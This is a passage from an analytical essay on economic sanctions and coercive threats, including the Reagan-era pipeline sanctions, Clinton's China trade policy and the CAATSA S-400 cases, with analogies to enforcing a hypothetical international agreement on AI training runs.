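Poland's communist government declared martial law on December 13, 1981, and outlawed the independent trade union Solidarity. Reagan blamed Moscow and warned the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that the United States would act if the repression continued. About a week later, he announced sanctions. He suspended licences for oil and gas equipment and other advanced technology, but only postponed talks on a new grain agreement (Reagan Library, 1981). According to Riddle, a site on Russian affairs, the United States damaged its credibility in this dispute because it was reluctant to bear the cost of its own sanctions.

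The equipment mattered because the Soviet Union was building a 4,650-kilometer pipeline to carry Siberian gas toward Western Europe. European companies were supplying the compressor stations to push the gas along, and the stations' turbines used rotors designed by the American company General Electric (GE). The December sanctions stopped GE from exporting them. On June 18, 1982, Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licenses, even if they had already signed contracts.

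The figures below come from the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982), except those for the two American companies, which come from *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold 1982), a briefing for Congress.

| Company | Soviet business at risk | What losing it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| General Electric (United States) | $175 million | Lost sales of rotors and other parts |
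| Caterpillar (United States) | $80 million | Lost sales of 200 pipelaying machines |
| Nuovo Pignone (Italy) | $560 million | Up to a year and a half of sales |
| AEG-Kanis (West Germany) | $250 million | A further $40 million loss for a nearly bankrupt parent company |
| John Brown (Britain) | About $250 million | Bankruptcy of its turbine subsidiary, with 1,700 jobs |
| Alsthom-Atlantique (France) | $60 million | Less than 3 percent of annual sales |

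Caterpillar's loss was a gain for the Japanese company Komatsu, which signed contracts to supply 900 pipelayers.

The CIA thought most of the European companies would probably have obeyed the ban if their governments had not intervened. The companies needed the Soviet orders, but they also needed American parts. John Brown was in the worst position because GE supplied the components for all its turbines, so John Brown could go bankrupt whether it obeyed or not.

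Britain ordered its companies to honor their contracts, using a 1980 law against foreign interference in its trade. France used a 1959 law to requisition the services of Dresser France, whose parent company in Dallas had just told it to stop work. A French freighter left Le Havre with three of the company's compressors that August. Washington responded by cutting off Dresser France and another French supplier, Creusot-Loire, from all American goods and technology. On August 31, four senior officials, including Secretary of State George Shultz, advised Reagan to soften the penalties. When Italian, British and German companies shipped their equipment over the following weeks, they lost access only to American oil and gas technology. By then, according to the CIA, European officials had drawn up lists of possible retaliation, including duties on American farm exports.

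Moscow had little reason to give in. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to start deliveries on time through existing pipelines and to reach nearly full volume about a year late. A slower buildup might cost it $1.5 billion a year for a year or two. Losing all Western compressors would have been much worse, because the Soviet Union would have had to take equipment from its domestic pipelines. But the CIA judged that Soviet leaders were probably confident of finding a solution with the Europeans. Soviet leaders also saw the sanctions as a chance to divide the Western alliance. In terms of Drezner's model, the damage to America's relations with its allies was a gain for Moscow.

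It was also unclear whether a concession over Poland would have ended the sanctions. Reagan had been urging the Europeans to abandon the pipeline since well before martial law, because he feared it would make them dependent on Soviet gas and earn Moscow money for military technology. Many Europeans therefore saw Poland as a pretext. Representative Henry Reuss, who chaired a hearing recorded in the Joint Economic Committee's *Soviet pipeline sanctions* (1982), complained that the administration had given no criteria for lifting the sanctions. If the administration wanted to stop the pipeline whatever happened in Poland, the sanctions were meant to deny Moscow the pipeline rather than to coerce it into a concession.

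Reagan lifted the sanctions on November 13, 1982. In a radio address published by the Reagan Library (1982), he said the allies had agreed to approve no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied other energy sources, to tighten controls on strategic exports, and to work toward a common credit policy. France said the same day that it was not a party to the agreement. When a reporter asked whether he had caved in, Reagan replied that the agreement was "what we set out to get". In June, however, he had said the objective was reconciliation in Poland, which was still under martial law. His preference for the allied agreement seems to have been sincere, because four days before lifting the sanctions he had privately called it more effective than they were (Reagan, 1982, *Diary Entry*).

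The Soviet Union, an adversary, conceded nothing over Poland, while America's allies made a small concession over trade. Drezner's model predicts that allies will concede more than adversaries, although these allies mostly promised studies and went ahead with the contracts they had already signed. The model has more trouble explaining why Washington pressured its allies at all, since a long dispute would have hurt both sides. Washington may have been thinking of the companies, which had much more to lose than the United States did. But the European governments also cared about jobs and sovereignty, and they overruled the companies.

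Allied resistance explains why Reagan ended the pipeline sanctions better than domestic politics does, though domestic politics helps to explain why he spared grain. American business groups opposed the pipeline sanctions, and in September the House of Representatives passed a bill to remove them. But the bill required the president to certify that the Soviet Union was not using forced labor on the affected projects, which Hardt and Gold thought unlikely. An embargo on AI hardware would also depend on companies in several countries, and even a sender with leverage over those companies could fail if their governments ordered them to keep selling.

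### China's trade status, 1993–94

Most-favored-nation status is the tariff treatment the United States gives most of its trading partners. Without it, Chinese exporters would have faced much higher tariffs. The Jackson Amendment, which linked trade to emigration, required the president to renew China's status every year. After the Chinese army killed pro-democracy demonstrators around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress twice passed bills that added human rights conditions for renewal. President George H. W. Bush vetoed both, as Dumbaugh (1998) recounts in *China's Most-Favored-Nation (MFN) Status*.

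Bill Clinton took office in 1993 with a promise to be tougher. On May 28 he renewed China's status for a year and set conditions for the next renewal in the White House's *Executive Order 12850*. Two were mandatory: renewal had to promote freedom of emigration, and China had to comply with a 1992 agreement on prison labor. It also had to make "overall, significant progress" in five areas:

- steps toward adhering to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights
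- releasing and accounting for people imprisoned for their political or religious beliefs
- humane treatment of prisoners
- protecting Tibet's religious and cultural heritage
- allowing foreign radio and television broadcasts.

Clinton announced the order beside leaders of Congress who had demanded the policy. He promised "a resolute insistence" on progress, and the secretary of state had to report by June 3, 1994. With this audience, a public promise and a deadline, Clinton was clearly trying to tie his own hands.

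China called the conditions unacceptable, although it appeared to have more to lose. It sold the United States about $31 billion of goods a year and bought about $8 billion, according to The Independent, and almost 40 percent of its exports went to the American market. These totals overstate both sides' likely losses, because higher tariffs would have stopped only some of China's sales and Beijing might not have retaliated against every American product. American importers and shoppers would also have paid part of the tariffs. But the gap in trade was large enough that the United States probably had the advantage.

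Beijing responded by showing American companies what they could lose. The Los Angeles Times article *China Knew U.S. Political Bottom Line* describes how the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, signed contracts worth $3.5 billion in Beijing while Clinton was in Seattle giving China's president a list of human rights concerns. The French prime minister arrived with a business delegation the next spring. China also received 61 members of Congress in the year before the deadline, compared with 11 in 1992. Beijing seems to have believed that the United States would back down if enough Americans saw the cost.

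American businesses made the same case at home. They urged Clinton not to endanger their position in China, and The American Prospect reports that industry lobbied over renewal by giving members of Congress estimates of job losses in their districts. In *Extending MFN to China Is the Right Thing* (Dole, 1994), the Senate Republican leader called Clinton's decision to give up the conditions a critical step for the wheat and aviation industries.

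On May 26, 1994, Clinton renewed China's trade status and dropped its link to human rights, though he agreed with his secretary of state that China had not made overall, significant progress on human rights. The only new trade sanction was a ban on imports of Chinese munitions, mainly guns and ammunition. Clinton (1994), in *The President's News Conference*, said that trade with China supported more than 150,000 American jobs and that no other country had joined the policy.

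China had made some concessions. It had resolved all outstanding emigration cases, signed a memorandum on prison labor, stated its adherence to the Universal Declaration and released several well-known dissidents. The first two matched the mandatory conditions, which were also the most specific. This fits the statistical finding that clear demands succeed more often, but these concessions were probably also the easiest for China to make.

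### Did business force Clinton's hand?

*Managing Policy Toward China Under Clinton* (Goldman 1995), a RAND study based partly on confidential interviews, concludes that specific business pressure, the obvious explanation, did not cause the reversal. It also concludes that attitudes had shifted among commercial, human rights and security groups. Clinton also mentioned North Korea's nuclear program, on which he wanted China's help.

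Robert Rubin, Clinton's economic adviser, gave another reason to doubt that lobbying made the difference. In the White House's *Press Briefing by National Security Advisor Tony Lake* (1994), he said that senior officials had agreed "from the beginning" that revoking China's status made no sense. If he meant the beginning of the policy, the administration had been bluffing for a year, but he may have meant only the beginning of the final review. Either way, officials could consider the potential loss of exports without being lobbied, so Goldman's finding doesn't show that the economic cost was unimportant.

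The public promise also bound Clinton less tightly than it seemed to. In 1992 the House had voted 345 to 74 to override Bush's second veto of human rights conditions. In 1994 it rejected a resolution to end China's trade status by 356 to 75, and passed a separate China bill only after removing its conditions. These votes were on different questions, and Democrats had less reason to embarrass Clinton than Bush, but much of the audience that might have punished Clinton for backing down no longer wanted the threat carried out.

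Drezner's model explains China's small concessions better than it explains the American retreat. If the trade totals of $31 billion and $8 billion were the two sides' costs of deadlock, the sender's condition from the simplified model would hold for any k above about 0.26, so even a sender with only moderate conflict expectations should have preferred deadlock to backing down. The true costs were probably closer, and China in 1994 was neither a firm ally nor a lasting rival, so the model's prediction is uncertain. But the model treats the United States as a single actor that adds up everyone's gains and losses. Aircraft makers and wheat farmers would have lost sales immediately, while the benefits of a weaker China, if there were any, would have been spread across the country. Domestic politics explains more here than in the pipeline dispute, even if lobbying did not decide the matter.

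The threat to revoke China's trade status became less useful after Clinton linked trade to human rights in 1993 and then reversed the decision. Dumbaugh thinks this did much to end the use of trade status as a policy tool. Congress turned to narrower sanctions aimed at specific Chinese activities.

### What three prominent cases can show

These cases are well known partly because they went badly. Leaders announced the measures on television, and allies or business groups fought them in public. Drezner distrusted such famous cases, so he uses the grain embargo and the pipeline sanctions only as "plausibility probes", a first check on his model before the statistical tests. Studying only American pressure on South Korea's nuclear program in the 1970s would give the opposite impression of what economic threats can do.

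Three cases chosen this way can't show how often threats against major powers succeed, or whether allies usually concede more than adversaries. They are also weak evidence about threats. The United States imposed the grain embargo without threatening it first, and its warning over Poland lasted about a week and did not specify the sanctions. Only the dispute over China's trade status involved a clear threat and enough time for China to respond.

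These cases are more useful for disproving general claims. The China dispute shows that a sender can back down even when it has a large trade advantage and has made its threat publicly. The pipeline dispute shows that control of an essential component may not be enough if allied governments refuse to help.

The losses from sanctions can also change quickly during a dispute. Soviet losses from the grain embargo were shrinking within a year because other countries already grew grain and could sell more of it. Advanced AI chips would be much harder to replace that quickly, so an embargo on them could hurt the target for longer. But the sender would also have to keep its own companies and allies behind the embargo for longer, and in all three cases American support gave way before the target did. A government might hold out longer if it thought a prohibited training run could endanger its own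 population, which would be a stronger reason than the United States had over martial law in Poland.

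## A comparison of like cases: Russian S-400 purchases by Turkey, India and China

The disputes of 1980 to 1994 involved different demands, goods and laws, so it is hard to say which difference explains how each ended. Three later cases are easier to compare. China, Turkey and India all received the same Russian air-defense missile system, the S-400, between 2018 and 2021, and the same American sanctions law covered all three purchases. The United States sanctioned China, its rival, within months. It sanctioned Turkey, a NATO ally, after almost a year and a half. It has not sanctioned India, which it was courting as a partner against China.

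The comparison is not perfectly controlled. China also bought Russian fighter jets, and India's missiles began to arrive under President Biden, while President Trump dealt with Turkey and China. But the law, the weapon and the seller were the same in all three cases, and the buyers' relations with Washington differed widely.

### What the law requires

Congress passed the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA) in 2017, in response to Russian interference in American elections. Section 231 requires the president to sanction any foreign person or agency that makes a "significant" transaction with Russia's defense or intelligence sectors, as the law firm Paul Weiss explains in *United States Imposes Sanctions on Turkey under CAATSA Section 231* (2020). These are secondary sanctions, which punish third parties for dealing with the main target, and their chief aim was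 to cut Russia's income from arms sales.

The president must choose at least five penalties from a list of twelve, which includes refusing export licenses, freezing assets and blocking access to American banks. The law therefore requires punishment but leaves the president considerable freedom over how much it hurts the buyer and American companies.

As Congress first wrote section 231, a waiver was almost impossible. The president had to certify that Russia had made significant efforts to reduce its cyberattacks. Defense Secretary James Mattis warned Congress that the law would punish countries that were moving away from Russian weapons but could not do so overnight, with India the most important example. In August 2018 Congress added an easier route. The president can now waive the sanctions by certifying, among other things, that:

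- the purchase would not endanger an alliance or significantly increase the risk to American weapons systems
- the buyer is reducing its reliance on Russian arms, or is cooperating with the United States on other critical security matters.

These conditions suit India well and Turkey badly, but Washington has not needed a waiver to spare India. Section 231 requires the president to impose sanctions only once the administration determines that a significant transaction has taken place. It sets no deadline for that determination, so an administration that doesn't want to sanction a buyer can put off making one indefinitely.

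### Three purchases

| | China | Turkey | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship with the United States | Rival | Treaty ally | Partner against China |
| First S-400 delivery | 2018 | July 2019 | 2021 |
| American response | Sanctions, September 2018 | Removal from the F-35 program, July 2019; sanctions, December 2020 | No sanctions |
| Position in late 2026 | Keeps the missiles | Still has the missiles; Trump says it will give them up | Has four systems of five, wants more |

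China had ordered its missiles and ten Su-35 fighter jets before CAATSA existed, but the deliveries came afterwards and counted as violations. On September 20, 2018, the United States sanctioned the Equipment Development Department, which buys weapons for the Chinese military, and its director, Li Shangfu. This was the first use of section 231, according to the law firm Akin Gump (2018). China protested and kept the weapons. After Li became defense minister in 2023, China refused to let him meet his American counterpart while the sanctions remained in force.

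Turkey agreed to buy the S-400 in 2017. American officials warned that operating it alongside the F-35, a stealth fighter that several NATO countries fly, could help Russia learn how to track the jet. Turkey had ordered 100 F-35s, and Turkish companies made parts for the program. The United States removed Turkey from the program within a week of the first missile delivery in 2019, and later that year Congress banned F-35 sales to Turkey for as long as it kept the S-400.

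The United States did not impose CAATSA sanctions on Turkey until December 14, 2020. That day, Secretary of State Michael Pompeo (2020) announced a ban on export licenses for Turkey's defense procurement agency, along with an asset freeze and visa restrictions on the agency's president and other officers. Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration Sanctions Turkey's Military Procurement Agency* (2020) describes the measures as long overdue.

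India signed a $5.43 billion contract for five systems on October 5, 2018. The State Department's *Notice of Department of State Sanctions Actions* (2018), published in the Federal Register the same day, set out the case against China's procurement department. India almost certainly knew the risk. It received three systems between 2021 and 2023, while the State Department told reporters that it had made no decision about sanctions. The fourth arrived in mid-2026, and the fifth may follow in early 2027, according to the Hindustan Times' *India could get its fifth S-400 system from Russia early next year* (2026).

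India's Defence Acquisition Council approved the purchase of additional S-400s in March 2026, according to IANS's *Russia fulfilling obligations* (2026). By September the government was considering five more, subject to a cabinet committee's final decision.

### Why the responses differed

The cost to the United States of sanctioning each country explains the order of the three responses fairly well. Washington had not sold weapons to China since the Tiananmen killings of 1989, so refusing export licenses to China's weapons buyers cost American companies little. India had become a large customer, with roughly $20 billion of American defense purchases since 2008, and sanctions could have stopped that trade from growing. Turkey fell in between, and the president limited the cost by aiming the sanctions at one agency.

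Cost does not explain why the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 program almost at once, then waited 17 months to impose the cheaper sanctions. Removing Turkey meant losing a buyer of 100 jets and finding new suppliers for the parts that Turkish companies made. Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of procurement, said at the time that moving the work would cost $500 million to $600 million.

The military risk to the F-35 explains that sequence. Of the three buyers, only Turkey was about to operate both the jet and a missile system that might be used to learn how to detect it. Removing Turkey from the F-35 program protected the aircraft even if Turkey kept the S-400. In the earlier model's terms, the benefit of acting (R) was large and did not depend on Turkish compliance, so the threat was credible despite its cost. The removal was mostly denial, though it also gave Washington something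 to offer back later.

This explanation cannot account for the sanctions on China, which had no prospect of buying the F-35. It also fits poorly with Trump's statement in February 2025 that he was paving the way to sell F-35s to India, which already had the S-400. No sale followed, but the remark suggests that the United States objected less firmly to India having both systems than to Turkey having both.

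Congress had the most influence on the timing of the sanctions on Turkey. Trump was reluctant to impose them and had said in 2019 that the previous administration had treated Turkey unfairly by not selling it American Patriot missiles. In December 2020 Congress passed a defense bill that declared the S-400 purchase a significant transaction and required sanctions within 30 days of becoming law. Bianet's *US sanctions Turkey's arms purchasing agency over S-400s* notes that both chambers had approved the bill before the sanctions came. The majorities were large enough to override a veto, so Trump could no longer avoid sanctions by delaying a decision, but he could choose the penalties by acting first.

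Congress treated India differently. It had loosened the waiver rules partly for India's benefit, and in July 2022 the House of Representatives approved an amendment urging President Biden to grant India a waiver, although the amendment did not become law. Congressional pressure therefore explains much of the difference between Turkey and India. But many members were angry about Turkey's 2019 offensive in Syria and worried about the F-35, and many wanted India's help against China, so the other explanations may have taken effect through Congress.

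The most popular explanation for why India avoided sanctions is its strategic value, and this is probably a correct one. The missiles could even help the United States, since India might use them against China. But strategic value did not protect Turkey from sanctions, although Turkey has NATO's second-largest army and controls the entrance to the Black Sea. Nor did it protect India from every penalty, since in August 2025 the Trump administration added a 25 percent tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil.

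Three cases are too few to separate the four explanations completely, especially since two of them overlap. India's value as a partner is a large part of why sanctioning it would harm the United States. Most plausibly, different explanations apply to different decisions. Washington removed Turkey from the F-35 program because of the military risk, and later sanctioned it because Congress forced it to. It held back from sanctioning India to avoid alienating it, while China was the easiest of the three to punish.

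An AI agreement could copy Congress's bill on Turkey, which stated that a violation had occurred and set a deadline for the penalty. This would close the loophole that spared India. But getting members to accept such a rule before they know which country will break the agreement would be harder than writing a bill for one country that Congress already wanted to punish.

### Why Turkey held out

The first half of the sanctions paradox fits Washington's choices, since it moved quickly against China, an adversary, and avoided a damaging dispute with India, a useful partner. The second half predicts that an ally with a lot to lose will make a significant concession, and this fits Turkey badly. Turkey stood to lose the F-35 jets, and the Pentagon estimated that Turkish companies would also miss more than $9 billion in work. Turkey took the missiles anyway and still had them in December 2026, more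 than seven years later.

One answer is that Turkey was an ally mostly in name. The United States was arming Kurdish fighters in Syria whom Turkey regarded as terrorists and sheltering the cleric whom Turkey blamed for the 2016 coup attempt. A government with these grievances might well expect further disputes and hesitate to give in. But this answer comes close to relabeling a relationship after seeing how the case ended, which Drezner warned against.

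The demand also left little room for compromise. Turkey's missiles are in storage, according to a Bloomberg report that Today.az's *Kremlin* (2026) summarizes. Storing them reduces the danger to American aircraft, but American law requires that Turkey no longer possess the system.

Losing the F-35 also gave Turkey reason to adjust. It bought upgraded F-16s from the United States after approving Sweden's NATO membership in 2024, ordered Typhoon fighters from Britain in 2025, and continued to develop its own fighter, as Global Rift's *Trump's F-35 Offer to Türkiye Tests a NATO Red Line* (2026) recounts. Each step made the F-35 a little less necessary. This resembles the adjustment problem that Morgan and Kobayashi described, although Turkey could still recover much of what it had lost and clearly wanted to.

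### The talks on relief

Trump promised to lift the sanctions during a visit to Ankara on July 7, 2026, saying "We don't want to sanction friends." When a reporter asked on October 2 why they were still in place, Trump gave no timetable for lifting them (Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump sees no obstacle to lifting Türkiye sanctions*). Turkey had meanwhile asked Russia to approve moving the missiles to another country. It has been discussing a transfer to the United Arab Emirates since July, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Xinhua's *Trump pledges F-35 sales to Türkiye after Ankara gives up S-400 system* (2026).

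On December 1, Trump announced that Turkey had agreed to "get rid of" the missiles and would get the jets. *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses* (Holland and Pamuk, 2026) reports that Turkey's defense ministry did not immediately comment. Two days later, Ankara had still not confirmed the agreement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Turkey was looking for somewhere to send the missiles and that American officials would have to verify the move.

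If Turkey does give up its S-400s, Drezner's supporters could call it a late concession by an ally, and skeptics could say that the United States got it by offering jets. Both would be partly right. The jets are a reward, but Washington took them away in 2019, and Congress made giving up the missiles the condition for getting them back.

The law seems to have helped Trump bargain, roughly as the theory of tied hands predicts. He clearly wanted to sell the jets and did not want to punish Turkey, so without the law he might have dropped the demand. Instead, he could tell reporters that "we just can't do it" as long as Turkey had the missiles. Global Rift cites experts who say the president cannot waive this condition.

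The same law makes the president's assurances less reliable. *CAATSA nedir?* (2026), from the Turkish news site Samanyolu Haber, reports that the president can end the CAATSA sanctions by certifying to Congress that Turkey has given up the missiles and will not buy similar ones, but Global Rift reports that lifting them requires Congress. Congress can also block the F-35 sale, which Israel is lobbying against, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Turkey could therefore send its missiles abroad and still not receive the jets, so it has good reason to want firm guarantees first.

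### Whether the law deterred other buyers

These three countries went ahead with their purchases, so their cases cannot show how many others decided not to buy. In January 2018 the State Department estimated that foreign governments had abandoned several billion dollars' worth of Russian arms purchases since CAATSA became law. It did not publish a list, and it had an interest in showing that the law worked.

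Some individual cases support the claim. The Philippines canceled an order for 16 Russian helicopters in 2022, after making a down payment, and its former defense secretary, Delfin Lorenzana, cited the risk of American sanctions. This case is the clearest because an official gave the reason and the country lost money by canceling. Indonesia signed a contract for 11 Su-35 jets in 2018 but gave up waiting for them in 2021 and turned to French and American aircraft, though it had also struggled to agree with Russia on how to pay. American officials warned Egypt that its own Su-35 order could lead to sanctions, and Egypt never received the jets.

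The Philippines, a treaty ally of the United States, conceded before Washington imposed any sanctions. A comparison of only Turkey, India and China would miss this case. This is the selection effect again, and it makes allies look less likely to concede than they are.

Trade figures point the same way but are harder to interpret. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that Russian arms exports fell by 64 percent between 2015–19 and 2020–24. The fall began before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so the war cannot explain all of it. But China was also learning to make weapons it had once bought from Russia, and India was buying more from France, Israel and the United States. CAATSA probably contributed, though nobody can say by how much. It may also have led some buyers to hide their deals. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Vietnam had planned to pay for Russian weapons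 through a joint oil venture in Siberia, partly to avoid American sanctions.

### What other governments could learn from India

The timing suggests that India's escape did not persuade other governments that the threat was empty. Indonesia and the Philippines gave up their purchases around or after when India received its first missiles without punishment. They seem to have understood that they were less important to Washington than India was. This agrees with the research finding that governments judge a threat by the sender's interests in the dispute at hand as well as by its record.

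Uneven enforcement may therefore weaken a threat less than a simple theory of reputation would predict, at least among countries that don't expect special treatment. It probably affected India more. India relied on Russian weapons long before CAATSA, and the S-400's performance in the 2025 conflict with Pakistan increased India's interest in buying more, so it might have ordered the additional systems anyway. But after five years of deliveries without sanctions, India had little reason to be deterred by the law.

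Under an AI agreement, the country most likely to be excused, as India was, would be one whose chips, models or military help the other members needed. Smaller states might still obey the limit after seeing this, but they are also the least able to carry out the largest training runs.

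## Threats made before a violation and after it

In pressing buyers of Russian weapons, the United States asked much less of the Philippines, which only had to cancel an order, than of Turkey, which had to give up missiles it already owned.

Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, uses "deterrence" for threats meant to keep an opponent from starting something and "compellence" for threats meant to make it act, which includes making it stop or reverse what it has already begun. The members of an AI agreement would rely on deterrence until someone started a prohibited training run, and would then need compellence.

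### Why reversing an act is harder

Schelling uses an example of two drivers to show who has to make the first move. A driver who parks across a road can wait, because the next driver has to decide whether to hit the parked car. Anyone who wants the parked car to move has to drive at it, fast enough that only the parked driver can prevent the crash. Similarly, a sender that wants to deter can announce a penalty and wait, but one that wants to compel usually has to start the punishment and keep it up until the target yields. It therefore has to choose a punishment it can bear for that long, which is a serious limit when the target is a central AI producer.

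A compellent threat also needs a deadline, unlike a demand never to start, which applies at all times. If the deadline is too early, the target can't comply in time, and if it is too late, the target may already have finished what it was told to stop. The target also has to know how much it must undo and whether the sender will then demand more.

Complying with a compellent threat is embarrassing because everyone can see it. China never had to admit that American threats kept it from taking the island of Quemoy, but the Soviet Union could hardly claim in 1962 that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. Schelling suggests that vague or private demands can make giving in less humiliating. This is in tension with Morgan and Kobayashi's finding that threats with specific demands succeed more often. A sender could make a specific demand in private, but not if the demand is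 to respect a limit already in a published agreement.

The money a target has already spent also matters, even if the target is perfectly rational. Suppose a prohibited model would be worth 7 to a government and would cost 3 to train, for a net gain of 4 at the start. Once the government has spent 2, it can get the model for only 1 more. Suppose also that its leaders would lose 1 by visibly giving in, and that sanctions would cost the country 10.

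| When the government decides | Gain from going ahead | Cost of visibly giving in | Chance of sanctions needed to change its mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 4 | 0 | 40% |
| Two-thirds of the way through | 6 | 1 | 70% |
| After the run, if it could still give up the model | 7 | 1 | 80% |

Even without these difficulties, the selection effect would probably give compellence a worse record than deterrence, because senders mostly use compellence after a target has defied a threat.

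Still, senders sometimes get a target to undo what it has done. In June 1945, French troops occupied a valley in northern Italy that France wanted to annex. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops left, and they did. France was an ally and its army could not operate without those supplies. Drezner's model predicts that threats are more likely to work when both conditions hold.

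### The promise to stop

The sender's assurance that it won't sanction a compliant target is also easier to believe under deterrence, because the sender demonstrates it every day that the target complies. Under compellence, the target has to give something up before it finds out whether the sender will keep its word.

The earlier condition for compliance, p·c<sub>T</sub> > v, left this out. Let q be the chance, in the target's eyes, that it will suffer the sanctions even if it complies. Defiance is then worth v − p·c<sub>T</sub> and compliance is worth −q·c<sub>T</sub>, so the target complies if

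$$(p-q)\,c_T > v$$

A threat deters only if sanctions are sufficiently more likely after a violation than after compliance. If the target would gain 4 from the violation and lose 10 from sanctions, the difference must exceed 40 percentage points. A sender that would punish defiance 90 percent of the time and compliance 60 percent of the time will therefore fail, while one that would punish them 60 and 10 percent of the time will succeed, even though it punishes defiance less often.

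Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power raises both probabilities. A strong state can easily carry out its threat, but it can just as easily make another demand, so it needs a reputation for leaving alone those who comply. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to islands administered by Japan. They varied whether China or the United States was the stronger military power in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had demanded more.

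On a five-point scale, making China stronger raised the credibility of its threat by about 0.4 and lowered the credibility of its assurance by about 0.2. Greater power still reduced resistance overall. A record of keeping the Vietnam deal raised the credibility of the assurance by about 0.35 without noticeably weakening the threat, and it made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist. The respondents were ordinary citizens reading about an invented crisis, and officials might weigh the same facts differently. But the experiment does separate belief in the threat from belief in the assurance, which are usually mixed together in historical cases.

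Libya shows why a record of restraint is hard to build. Muammar Qaddafi gave up his nuclear program after 2003, having repeatedly sought and received assurances that Washington would not try to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States joined the military intervention against his government. A change of president can also undermine such a record. A review published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, cites President Trump's reversal of the Iran nuclear deal as evidence of how tempting it is to abandon a commitment made by a president from the other party.

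Lifting sanctions may bring the target little relief even when the sender is sincere, because companies are unsure what they may sell. Miller (2019), who studies nuclear proliferation, recommends clearer legal rules on permitted business and government export credits to restart trade. Miller also advises putting nuclear restraint ahead of other disputes instead of making relief depend on all of them. The members of an AI agreement would face the same choice with China or the United States, since they have disputes with both that are unrelated to training runs.

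### South Korea in 1975 and the nuclear tests of 1998

In the mid-1970s South Korea arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium, a bomb material, from used reactor fuel. It canceled the purchase under pressure from the United States. South Korea already had a weapons program, so Washington was asking it to stop something it had started. But it had only ordered the plant, and canceling an order is cheaper and easier to explain away than dismantling a factory.

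The Glenn Amendment of 1994 put India and Pakistan under a standing, almost automatic threat of sanctions. A nuclear test by any country that was not a recognized nuclear power triggered seven penalties, including an end to most aid, military sales and government-backed credit. Morrow and Carriere (1999), in *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan*, note that the president could delay the penalties for 30 days but could not waive them. India still tested five devices in May 1998. The tests seem to have taken American intelligence completely by surprise, according to *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* (1998), a briefing for Congress, so Washington had no chance to repeat the threat at the last moment. Pakistan tested its own devices about two weeks later, after seeing the United States sanction India.

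President Clinton imposed the sanctions as the law required, but Congress then loosened its own law. Pakistan was the third-largest foreign buyer of American wheat and was about to hold an auction when the Senate voted 98 to 0 in July to exempt farm credits. In October Congress let the president waive most of the remaining sanctions for a year, which he did in November. A year later Congress made the waiver power permanent and extended it to older sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* observes that Pakistan was then better off under American nonproliferation law than at any time since 1990, although it had since tested six bombs. The article also attributes the retreat to the growing influence of Indian Americans and to companies interested in the Indian market.

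The sanctions hurt both India and Pakistan. Morrow and Carriere found that net capital flows into India in the second quarter of 1998 were $4.2 billion lower than a year earlier, a drop equal to about 1 percent of national output. India made up most of the loss by selling bonds to Indians living abroad. Pakistan suffered much more. The United States eased the sanctions too soon for anyone to know whether they would have changed either country's policy.

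It was also unclear how India and Pakistan could comply, since no one can take back a nuclear test. The State Department asked them to stop further tests, sign the test ban treaty, stop making bomb material and keep their weapons undeployed, among other things. These requests were reasonable, but they amounted to a new negotiation about the future. American interests had changed as well. Senator Richard Lugar warned that sanctions might destabilize Pakistan, and that an unstable Pakistan with nuclear weapons was not in America's interest. Pakistan's weakness, which had made the threat stronger before the test, was now a reason not to carry it out. Governments might similarly hesitate to carry out a threat against a country that had just trained a dangerous AI model and had to keep it out of other hands.

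### Russia before and after February 2022

American officials knew by the fall of 2021 that Russia intended to widen its war in Ukraine, so they had months to threaten Moscow before it acted. In December and January, President Biden, Secretary of State Antony Blinken, French president Emmanuel Macron and the head of NATO all warned Russia of severe economic costs, and Biden warned Vladimir Putin directly. Putin's economic officials briefed him on the likely damage a month before the invasion.

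Drezner's *Lose-Lose* gives several reasons why this failed. Control over Ukraine was Putin's highest strategic priority, so v was enormous. Russia had been preparing for sanctions since 2014 and held more than $600 billion in currency reserves. European leaders also left doubt about whether they would join. Germany's chancellor, for example, would not say plainly that an invasion would end the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline.

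The sanctions were harsher than Moscow had expected, as Russian officials admitted. The allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and around a thousand Western companies announced that they were leaving or cutting back. A target that underestimates c<sub>T</sub> is as hard to deter as one that underestimates p, but the allies could not easily correct the mistake, because Russia could have moved some of the money if they had revealed the plan to freeze the reserves.

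For a few weeks, some Western officials hoped that the shock of sanctions would force Putin to stop. The ruble fell from 75 to 143 per dollar, and the central bank raised its interest rate above 20 percent. But the government restricted transfers abroad, increased spending and arrested protesters. The economy shrank by about 2 percent in the first year, less than the 10 to 15 percent forecasters had expected, partly because Europe could not afford to stop buying Russian energy at once. By the spring of 2022, Western officials were describing the sanctions as a way to weaken Russia's army and economy, a strategy known as denial.

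| Case | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Canceled the plant under pressure | Did not arise |
| India and Pakistan | Tested despite an automatic penalty | Kept their weapons; sanctions mostly gone in six months |
| Russia | Invaded despite explicit threats | Did not withdraw |

These cases alone do not show that deterrence is easier, since it failed in two of the three. South Korea also depended on the United States for its defense, while Russia was an adversary, so Drezner's model would have predicted both results without reference to timing. However, after both failures of deterrence, the sender tried to undo the violation with sanctions, and neither attempt worked.

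### Could a fully believed threat have prevented the invasion?

Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026), in *Can sanctions deter wars?*, try to answer this with an economic model. Russia and Ukraine have a dispute that they can settle with a payment or concession. Each leader privately knows how much a war would hurt and has reason to misreport it to get better terms, so talks sometimes fail and war follows. The chance of peace is

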